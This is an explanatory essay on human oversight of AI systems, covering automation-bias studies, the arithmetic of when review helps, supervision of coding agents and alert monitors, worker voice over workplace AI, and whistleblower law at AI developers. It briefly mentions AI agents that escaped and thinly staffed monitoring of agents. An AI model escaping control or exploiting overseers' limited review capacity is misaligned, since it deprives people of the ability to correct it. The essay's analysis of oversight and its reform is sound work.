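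Job design affects the other items too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops, argues that a motivating job makes overseers more likely to have fitting intentions, although designers can't prevent deliberate bad faith. For example, a bank might rotate staff between reviewing the system's recommendations and handling applications themselves, which would also keep their skills in use.

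### What experiments have found

Green reviewed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion and 7 required "meaningful" human input. He concluded that the vast majority of research on how people use algorithms contradicted the policies' assumption that people can oversee them. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from risk scores, typically to detain people whom the algorithm would have released, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly when they did so. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong.

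This was a narrative review, without a pooled estimate, and the evidence predates today's language models. A later meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) supports part of it. It combined 106 experiments on many kinds of AI system, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better alone, but the combination beat both when the person was better alone.

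The same meta-analysis found that people with AI did considerably better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. A bank that gives its loan officers an AI system may therefore make better decisions than before, even if the AI alone would do slightly better. Critics of oversight often compare people using AI with AI alone, while defenders compare them with people alone, so both can be right. Most of the experiments involved decisions, and the results for creative tasks were more favourable.

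Discrimination is harder for overseers to catch, because a single case rarely reveals it. In a study published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a program designed to be fair or one that discriminated. They followed both programs about equally often, so their oversight didn't stop the discrimination. The fair program reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own biases still had an effect. In interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and many wanted guidance on when to override the advice.

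The loan officer has the same difficulty. If the system refuses one woman a loan, the refusal may look reasonable, and only a comparison of thousands of decisions would show that it refuses women more often than similar men. A bank can make that comparison with statistics that a reviewer working case by case doesn't have. The experiment used purpose-built advice programs, so it can't show how professionals would respond to a chatbot that argues for its recommendation.

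A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model, GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the model's advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who saw advice without the errors. The training didn't fully protect doctors from errors in the advice. But both groups had AI advice, so part of the gap reflects how much correct advice helps, and the trial can't show how the doctors would have scored without AI.

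Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that an overseer needs. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

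In a randomised trial on learning, published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an assistant based on GPT-4o. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster at the tasks, and they scored 50% on a later quiz, against 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write everything. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026. A better one might leave fewer mistakes for an overseer to catch, but beginners would then have less reason to learn this skill.

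People rely less on wrong advice if a system requires them to form their own view before it shows its output, although they tend to like such systems less. Practising on real errors helps people recognise similar ones later. Green accepts that these measures can improve oversight but notes that training has never entirely removed automation bias.

### When review makes results worse

Whether a reviewer reduces the number of errors depends on three rates. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. The error rate after review is

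*e*(1 − *h*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

The first part counts the errors she misses and the second the errors she creates. Review lowers the total only if

*h* × *e* > *f*(1 − *e*)

Suppose the loan system gets 2% of its 200 daily recommendations wrong, and the officer corrects half of these errors but wrongly overturns 5% of the correct recommendations.

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| System errors that remain | 4 | 2 |
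| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | 0 | 9.8 |
| Total errors | 4 | 11.8 |

She looks careful, and she is right about 95% of the recommendations that she should accept. But correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of unnecessary changes outweighs her corrections. A reviewer who corrects half of the errors has to become more selective as the system improves:

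| System's error rate | Highest share of correct outputs she can overturn without increasing errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

A reviewer will probably also catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

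Counting errors treats both kinds as equally harmful, which is often wrong. In the example, the review removes 2 system errors and adds 9.8 of the officer's own, so it is still worthwhile if a system error does more than 4.9 times as much harm as an officer's error. In cancer screening, a missed tumour could easily do more harm than five unnecessary follow-up scans. For a loan, the two mistakes may cost the bank similar amounts, but a wrongful refusal also harms the applicant, so the bank shouldn't be the only one to decide how to weigh them.

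Limiting review to doubtful cases can change the result. Suppose a filter selects 20 of the 200 cases, including 3 of the 4 errors. At the same rates as before, the officer corrects 1.5 errors and adds 0.85, leaving 3.35 errors in total. She also has 24 minutes for each case instead of 2.4, so she might do better than these rates, but nobody would review the fourth error. Sterz and colleagues describe a related method, in which the system proposes a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the system proceeds alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

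To use the rule, a deployer has to measure *h* and *f*, which few do. It can measure them by mixing cases with known answers into reviewers' normal work, much as airports project images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. But if the deployer inserts too many errors, reviewers will become more alert and the test will overstate how many real errors they catch.

### Supervising agents

The loan officer reviews separate decisions of the same kind, but an AI agent carries out long chains of different actions, and one action may be safe only because of those before it. Article 14 wouldn't cover most of this work anyway, because writing software isn't normally a high-risk use under the Act.

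Coding agents often ask the user for approval before they change a file or run a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. It was promoting a new feature that lets software approve some actions instead. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But a user who has approved the last 50 requests has little reason to read the next one closely.

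In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let Claude Code act without individual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose above 40% as they gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. This may be a better use of attention, but it fails if the user looks away or notices an action too late to undo it. A deployer could therefore let routine actions proceed and require approval only for those that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or sending money.

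Code review has become a bottleneck at some companies. In 2025 Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, used data on more than 10,000 developers to compare teams. Developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, but each change took 91% longer to review. The comparison can't prove that AI caused the difference, and the reviews may have taken longer because the changes were larger.

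A person reviewing code written by AI agents can quickly fall behind. A 2006 study of code review at Cisco suggested that reviewers find fewer defects once they go faster than about 500 lines an hour. Suppose that one engineer supervises ten agents, each of which writes 1,000 lines a day. At 400 lines an hour, reading one day's output would take her 25 hours. If she reviews a random tenth of it and spots half of the serious faults in what she reads, she has a 5% chance of catching any given serious fault. She would do better to read every change to security settings or payment code and sample the rest. Otherwise the company has to hire more reviewers or have the agents write less code.

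Automatic monitors can select which actions a person reviews, as in OpenAI's safeguards for internal use of Astra. This saves time, but the person depends on the monitor to find the cases that need review. If each of 1,000 agents triggers two alerts a day and each alert takes five minutes to investigate, a company needs about 167 hours of staff time a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A company that says that people oversee its agents should therefore be able to state how many alerts its staff receive and how many they investigate.

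Developers have published some figures on how closely they supervise AI in their own engineering and research. At Anthropic, the average number of consecutive actions Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 in February 2025 to 21.2 in August 2025, while the number of human messages per conversation fell from 6.2 to 4.1. In a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Staff were still checking most of the work but intervening less often. Agents have become far more capable since, so the 2025 figures probably understate how independently they now work. The figures also don't show whether human input corrected anything. Regulators would learn more if developers regularly reported the information on human steering and expert review that Charnock and colleagues want disclosed.

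### Who takes the blame

Putting a person in charge of an AI system also affects who gets blamed when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator in Elish's account absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it.

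A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can happen. An Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately and doing too little to prevent complacency among its drivers. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

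Green describes a similar pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the chief called the investigative work "sloppy". He had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors bore more responsibility than the officers because they chose to use such an inaccurate system. He adds that human oversight lets an agency praise an algorithm as better than its staff and then blame the staff for failing to correct it.

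According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets three of the four conditions (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) is morally responsible for the result, and one who lacks any of these three is not. A deployer that gives the loan officer 2.4 minutes per case therefore can't fairly blame her for an error that takes 20 minutes to find. *Don't blame me* (2026) found similar judgments in an experiment on overseeing drones, where participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a crash than those who had a choice. Overseers who feel less responsible may avoid guilt, but employers and prosecutors can still blame them.

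Overseers should sometimes be accountable. Vasquez had working brakes and could have watched the road, and people may pay more attention if they expect to explain their decisions. Several people can be responsible at once. The harder problem is that punishment tends to fall on the person nearest the accident, while those who set staffing levels are less easily connected to it.

Civil liability already corrects part of this, because employers usually have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work. Legislators could also bar a company from using an overseer's mistake as a defence unless it had tested whether people in her position could catch that kind of error. This would give companies a reason to measure *h* and *f*.

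### Making the institution justify the system

Green's two-stage proposal for government agencies is meant to move the main check from the individual overseer to the institution that adopts the algorithm.

In the first, the agency explains in writing why it should use the algorithm. Green would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however good the oversight. For other uses, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could largely automate a decision that follows fixed rules, such as whether an applicant's income is below a limit. A person should decide alone if the case needs individual judgement and the algorithm is unreliable. In cases between these two, people should keep making the decision unless evidence shows that the algorithm improves their work. The agency would get that evidence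 from experiments, first with members of the public, who are cheaper to recruit, and then with the staff who would use the system. It would keep monitoring after adoption.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the algorithm without approval. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's permission before using it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests using the existing procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and has to respond to public comments.

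Sterz and colleagues partly disagree with Green's pessimism. They accept that the evidence is mixed, but think it is too early to dismiss human oversight when there is no agreement on what makes it effective. Many of the failures in Green's review involved people who lacked time, information or independence, so bad working conditions may explain them better than a limit on human ability. Oversight has also succeeded, as when staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the wrong risk scores caused by a fault in a child-welfare algorithm. Unlike a reviewer who sees only a score, they had other information about the families. Green cites this case but treats it as an exception.

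Both positions would require a deployer to show that its overseers can do the job. They differ mainly over what happens without such proof. Green would keep the algorithm out of use, whereas Article 14 lets a provider sell a system whose oversight has never been tested on real overseers.

Cost is a more practical objection to Green's plan. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, a researcher needs about 2,500 ordinary cases to observe 50 errors. A major update could then make the result obsolete. A small town could hardly afford such an experiment for every tool, but it could share results with other towns that use the same system, or the state could make the vendor pay. Delaying a system can also do harm if the existing process is worse, as it may be where unaided officials are slow or biased. Green's plan allows for this in principle, because the agency can present evidence that the algorithm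 improves on current practice.

His approval stage is harder to apply to private companies because they have no city council to ask. A regulator could still apply the first stage by requiring measurements of how often human overseers catch errors and how often they wrongly override the system before a high-risk system goes into use. For an agent that a developer runs internally, the same test would measure how many actions its staff can review in a day, and the developer would have to limit the agent's work to what they can handle.

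## Giving workers a say over AI at their workplace

A loan officer with 2.4 minutes per applicant can overturn an AI system's recommendation, but she can't reduce her caseload, and the bank may have bought the system without asking her. Worker voice can give employees some influence over caseloads and software purchases. It can also help people managed by software, such as a courier whose app may suspend his account.

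Most disputes so far concern algorithmic management, the use of software to assign work, monitor staff or help decide whom to discipline. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* reports an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one such tool, against 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Many of these tools are simple programs, but workers usually have the same rights when an employer brings in one built on a frontier model.

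### Five strengths of worker voice

| Form | What workers can do | If the two sides disagree | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Learn that the employer will use a system | The employer goes ahead | EU AI Act |
| Consultation | Comment before the employer decides | The employer replies, then goes ahead | EU Platform Work Directive |
| Bargaining | Negotiate terms and, in many countries, strike | There is no new contract until one side gives way | Hollywood writers' contract |
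| Co-decision | Withhold an agreement that the employer needs | A neutral body decides | German Works Constitution Act |
| Veto | Refuse a use outright | The employer can't go ahead | Highest risk level at Deutsche Telekom |

This ranking describes legal power, which workers may be unable to use. Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues (2024) stress in *Human-centered AI through employee participation* that the effect of a right depends on the workers' organisation, knowledge and position in the company. A union that can shut down an industry may achieve more than a small works council with a formal right of co-decision.

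### Information and consultation in EU law

From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. A bank would have to tell its staff about software that scored their performance, but it wouldn't have to wait for their response before using it. The duty may not cover the loan officer's credit-scoring system, because that system assesses applicants and the duty concerns workers who are themselves subject to a system. Member states and collective agreements can give workers more rights.

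In *Regulating AI at Work*, the Oxford law professor Adams-Prassl criticises the Act as a product safety law that gives individuals no meaningful rights. He would make employers tell worker representatives what data a management system uses, how it weighs them and what it produces, and answer further questions within a month. Representatives could also get the data of individual workers who consent, in machine-readable form. A union could then check whether night-shift staff get lower scores than day staff, which no single worker could see.

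The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers the estimated 43 million people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It bans dismissal by algorithm and limits the data that platforms may collect. For example, they may not monitor private conversations or predict who will join a union. Workers can ask for a human review of significant decisions.

Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change an automated system. The platform describes its plan, the representatives study it and give their opinion, and the platform responds before it decides, though it can reject their advice. Representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must cover the expert's reasonable costs.

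Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. By late November only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Lithuania joined the three before the deadline, according to an EUobserver count cited in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic met parts of the directive.

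The delay matters because, as with the Product Liability Directive, a worker can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. A late law may still be better than a bad one. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk that the Czech government will use the platform work directive to weaken labour law in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

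The directive does not cover ordinary employees, such as warehouse staff, even if their employer manages them with the same kind of software. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers. The Commission has consulted unions and employers on the subject while preparing a Quality Jobs Act, which it planned to propose by the end of 2026.

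The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, has worked on a global standard for platform work. Its 2025 conference decided to pursue a binding convention and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The draft covered information about automated systems and human review of some decisions. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it.

### The Hollywood writers' contracts

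Under American labour law, an employer must bargain with a recognised union over pay and working conditions, but it doesn't have to accept the union's demands. The Writers Guild of America's *Memorandum of Agreement for the 2026 WGA Theatrical and Television Basic Agreement* (2026) sets out how talks begin. Either side gives written notice 60 to 90 days before the contract expires, and the two sides start negotiating within 30 days. Members then vote on the agreement, and arbitrators settle later disputes over its meaning.

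In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days after contract talks with the studios failed. The contract that ended the strike lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, but studios can't require them to use it. Studios must also disclose when material they give a writer came from AI, and they can't treat AI output as a writer's work, which protects writers' credits and pay.

The 2026 contract keeps these protections and adds one on training data. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, a studio that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the guild, which can ask to discuss the licence and any payment. The studio doesn't have to pay, according to Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026). The clause has no effect on a developer that trains on scripts without a licence.

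The new contract runs until May 2030, four years instead of the usual three, which is a long time to leave AI terms unchanged. Film and television actors also accepted a four-year deal, which their leaders say protects them against synthetic performers. More than 90% of those who voted approved the actors' deal, but only about 19% of eligible members voted (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*).

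### German works councils and monitoring technology

Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act requires employers to get their works council's agreement before introducing technology to monitor staff. Courts apply this to any technology that can monitor staff, whatever the employer intends.

1. The employer informs the council while it is still planning.
2. The council can call in an outside expert at the employer's expense. Since 2021 the law has presumed that it needs one when it has to assess AI.
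3. The two sides negotiate a works agreement. It might settle what the system records, who can see the records and whether managers may use them to discipline anyone.
4. If they can't agree, either side can go to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. Its decision binds them.
5. If the employer goes ahead anyway, the council can seek an injunction, as Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) explains.

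CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), a guide for employers, calls this a veto, although strictly it is not one because the conciliation committee can overrule the council. Still, an employer that wants a tool by spring may compromise rather than spend months in conciliation.

The right depends on whether an employer can use a system to monitor staff, not on how dangerous a model is. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts. The court found that the company had no means of monitoring staff because it couldn't see what they typed. The right would not cover a much more capable model used in the same way, but it would cover a simple time-recording program.

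### Deutsche Telekom's AI agreement

Deutsche Telekom shows what a strong works council can negotiate. In 2022 the company had more than 90,000 employees in Germany, and nearly 80% of its workforce belonged to a union. Management and the group works council, which represents staff across the company, had been signing agreements on digital technology since 2016. According to Haipeter and colleagues, the council found that negotiating separately over each new tool took too long, especially because AI was changing quickly.

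In October 2022 the two sides signed an "AI Manifesto" with general rules for all AI systems:

- Only people may draw conclusions about staff that have legal or similarly serious effects. This rules out dismissal by software alone.
- AI may not control employees' performance or behaviour, or analyse their emotions.
- Employees must know when they are dealing with a learning machine, and can ask for a review of a conclusion that affects them.
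- The council receives early information about a system's data and how the company will test it. A joint group of experts follows the testing.

The council also developed five risk levels, which determine how closely it examines a system.

| Level | Kind of system | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no potential to harm staff | Existing rules apply |
| 2 | Reduces employees' freedom to make decisions | Management explains the system and assesses its risks |
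| 3 and 4 | Could use sensors to detect and process behaviour | Approval in advance, or a ban |
| 5 | Could monitor behaviour or performance, with consequences for pay | The council rejects it |

Suppose the company wants a tool that assigns calls to service staff and can also time each person's calls. Management informs the council, and together they describe the tool in a standard profile. If the timings could affect pay, the tool belongs at level 5. The council may still accept it if an evaluation shows that the company has ruled out using the timings this way. If the profile raises no concerns, the two sides don't have to negotiate a new agreement, so the company can start using harmless tools sooner.

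Council members told the researchers that they had rarely used their veto, and that when they did, it was often only because of misunderstandings. Management may have stopped proposing tools that the council would reject, or the council may have accepted too much. The study can't settle this, because it relied on documents and interviews with council members. It briefly compares Telekom with Siemens, which had no general company agreement on AI, and with IBM Germany, which has had one since 2020. It doesn't count privacy breaches or unfair dismissals at any of the three companies. A year after the signing, Haipeter and colleagues thought the new rules were still in a learning phase.

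In May 2026 the union ver.di won longer protection against dismissal for staff under an agreement covering about 60,000 Telekom employees, according to WageIndicator's *Germany* (2026). The union won this through collective bargaining on pay and jobs, so it isn't evidence that the Manifesto saved anyone's job.

Other cases suggest that worker representatives can limit monitoring, but they need some legal power to do it. Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady compared contact centres at two similar telecommunications companies in Germany and Norway. At both companies, worker representatives protected staff privacy and discretion from software for remote monitoring and scheduling. The representatives relied on different combinations of co-determination rights, data protection law and established cooperation with management, so the German system isn't the only one that can work.

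### California's limits on dismissal by software

Most American workers have no union or works council to negotiate such rules. California has instead given employees individual rights when employers use software to help discipline or dismiss them. Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions backed the bill, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 947* (2026).

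From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) adds three duties for an employer that relies primarily on one:

- A person must corroborate the system's output, and the employer can't use the output if that person fails to do so or finds it misleading.
- The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person checked the result.
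- It must describe the employee's own data that the system used, if the employee asks.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and would usually have required employers to give notice before using a system (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). California now protects employees but not self-employed gig workers, whereas the EU's directive covers only platform workers.

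One weakness of the duty to corroborate is that the act lets the reviewer rely on the same data that the software used. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for frequent absence. Her personnel file shows that she was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the output. But a reviewer who looked only at the timecards would confirm the absences and might never discover the reason for them.

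The rule on proof is stronger. Once a case shows that an employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the act. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, let employers decide for themselves that the rules didn't apply. But California's regulators need to hear about a case first, and an employer that denies relying on the software won't send the notice.

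The fine is only $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager four hours at $60 an hour, it costs $240. If the fine were the only penalty, skipping the review would be cheaper unless the chance of being fined were above 48% ($240 ÷ $500). But the state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek court orders and punitive damages, which matter more to a large employer.

A union can waive the act in a collective agreement that covers pay and working conditions and protects workers from algorithmic management. A strong union could use this to get rules that suit its industry better, but the act doesn't specify how much protection the agreement must contain, so a weak union might trade the act's protections for higher pay.

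Two companion laws take effect in January 2027. AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions, with an exception for safety. SB 951 requires employers to state in their layoff notices which jobs they are automating and with what kind of technology. Neither law lets workers help decide whether to introduce the technology.

### What the evidence can show

The strongest studies are about workers on company boards. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) studied a German reform of August 1994. Smaller stock corporations founded before the reform had to keep giving workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors top managers, while those founded afterwards did not. Companies founded shortly before and after the date were otherwise similar, so comparing them comes close to an experiment. Worker representation had little effect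 on wages, and companies with worker representatives built up more capital.

This is good evidence that a minority of board seats doesn't deter investors. It doesn't show what works councils achieve, because they have different powers. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer also studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. Productivity rose slightly, but job quality improved little, if at all. The Finnish representatives mostly exchanged information with managers and had little power over decisions, which suggests that information and consultation alone may achieve little.

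Alison Morantz (2013) compared safety in unionised and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Unionised mines had 14–32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29–83% fewer deaths, depending on the method. They also reported more minor injuries, perhaps because their miners were less afraid to report them. Morantz adjusted for differences such as mine size, but other differences may explain part of the result. The result may also apply less well to AI, because miners can see or hear many of the dangers around them, whereas a nurse or programmer may have no sign of a hidden fault in a model.

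In early 2022 the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 firms in finance and manufacturing in seven countries about AI. Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology tended to be more positive about AI's effect on their performance and working conditions. This doesn't establish that consultation made the difference, because the OECD surveyed people only once and a considerate employer may both consult its staff and choose better tools. The survey also predates ChatGPT.

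Polls are weaker evidence still, because they can show that people want a say but not that having one makes work safer. The wording of the questions may also affect how many people say they want one. The AFL-CIO, which sponsors polls on workers' attitudes to AI, also campaigns for more bargaining over it.

This research gives reasonable support to the idea that organised workers can improve safety and limit monitoring in their own workplaces, and little support to the fear that giving workers any power stops investment. None of it measures whether worker voice reduces the severe risks of frontier models.

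### Objections and limits

Employers' most common objection is that these rights slow the adoption of AI and add costs. In *Automated Decision-Making System, Tech Displacement Notification Bills Clear Senate* (2026), the California Farm Bureau opposed SB 947 because of new compliance requirements and potential liability. A German employer can lose months if it involves its works council late, but involving the council early can save time. According to the CHRO Association's guide for employers, councils that help introduce AI report higher acceptance and smoother workflows. The guide also recommends agreements on categories of AI use, which don't need replacing whenever a tool changes.

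Workers' knowledge can also improve the system. Adams-Prassl describes how workers at BT Group, a British telecommunications company, helped build the software that would assign their repair jobs. The company saved money and matched people to jobs more accurately, while the workers kept some control over their schedules. This is a single success chosen as an example, so it isn't evidence of how often involving workers has these results.

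Many workers have no union or works council to represent them, which is a harder problem. About 10% of American employees belong to a union, and only about 6% in the private sector. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a works council, although those with one employ roughly 40% of the workforce. A law that gives rights only to existing representatives will not reach workers at most small firms. Individual rights like California's reach more people, but a dismissed employee then has to challenge the employer alone.

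Representatives may also lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI system. Haipeter and colleagues report that councils in small and medium-sized firms often feel overwhelmed and mostly react to management's plans. A project by the German metalworkers' union IG Metall and its partners gave councils outside advisers and up to ten workshops each. Such help can work, but it is expensive, and only about 20 of the nearly 100 companies that took part reached agreements on digital technology.

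Worker representatives don't speak for everyone an AI system affects. A bank's union might reasonably fight for smaller caseloads, which would also help loan applicants, but it might resist a fairer lending system that threatened its members' jobs.

The greatest limit of these rights for frontier AI is that they bind the employer, while the developer is often a different company in another country. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, the directive applies to work in the EU wherever the platform has its headquarters, but that helps only when the platform itself controls the system. A German works council can make a hospital switch off a monitoring function or postpone using a product, but it can't make an American developer retrain the model or hand over its safety tests. Hospitals could demand some of this information in their purchase contracts, and they would have a better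 chance of getting it if they bought as a group.

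## Giving AI companies' staff and the public a say over development

A developer's staff are better placed than a hospital's works council to influence how the company makes its models. They use new models before any customer or regulator knows about them, and they see the test results and logs. But they don't necessarily have the power to fix the problems they see. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats about two OpenAI employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the lawmakers, who cite The New York Times, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

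Staff who get such an answer can take the danger to an authority, go public with colleagues or try to bargain.

### Legal protection for people who report dangers

A whistleblower law has to settle who may report, what they may report and to whom.

| | California SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work link to the company | Current and former employees, independent contractors |
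| Subject | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a security weakness, or a substantial and specific danger |
| Recipient | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | The company or an authority; the public in limited cases | The company, federal authorities or Congress |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Reporting tool since November 2025; protection against retaliation since August 2026 | Not passed |

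SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief its directors quarterly. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This burden on the company matters because motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

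The Californian law leaves many people who might notice a danger unprotected. An engineer who finds one by chance may not qualify, because managing such risks isn't her job, and contractors don't qualify at all. Sayidali and colleagues object most to the requirement that a danger meet the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The federal bill would replace that requirement with a standard that has protected government employees for decades.

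The bill offers no financial reward, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The draft Great American AI Act had its own version of these protections, but its sponsors split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

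The European AI Office's encrypted online tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. A worker in San Francisco can use it too, but European employment law gives her little protection against an American employer. Even with the tool, the Commission learned of some escaped AI agents from the press.

### What two open letters achieved

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put his shares worth nearly $2 million at risk. The company backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the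 risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

Engadget lists the letter's four demands: no retaliation, an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public, a culture of open criticism, and no agreements that stop staff from speaking out. No company had to reply. Legislation reflects the letter's concerns most clearly. SB 53 and Grassley's bill both address the gap it described, although other people were also campaigning for such laws.

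"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had far more support. The launch-day list, as copied by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts thought turning to the government was practical because a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

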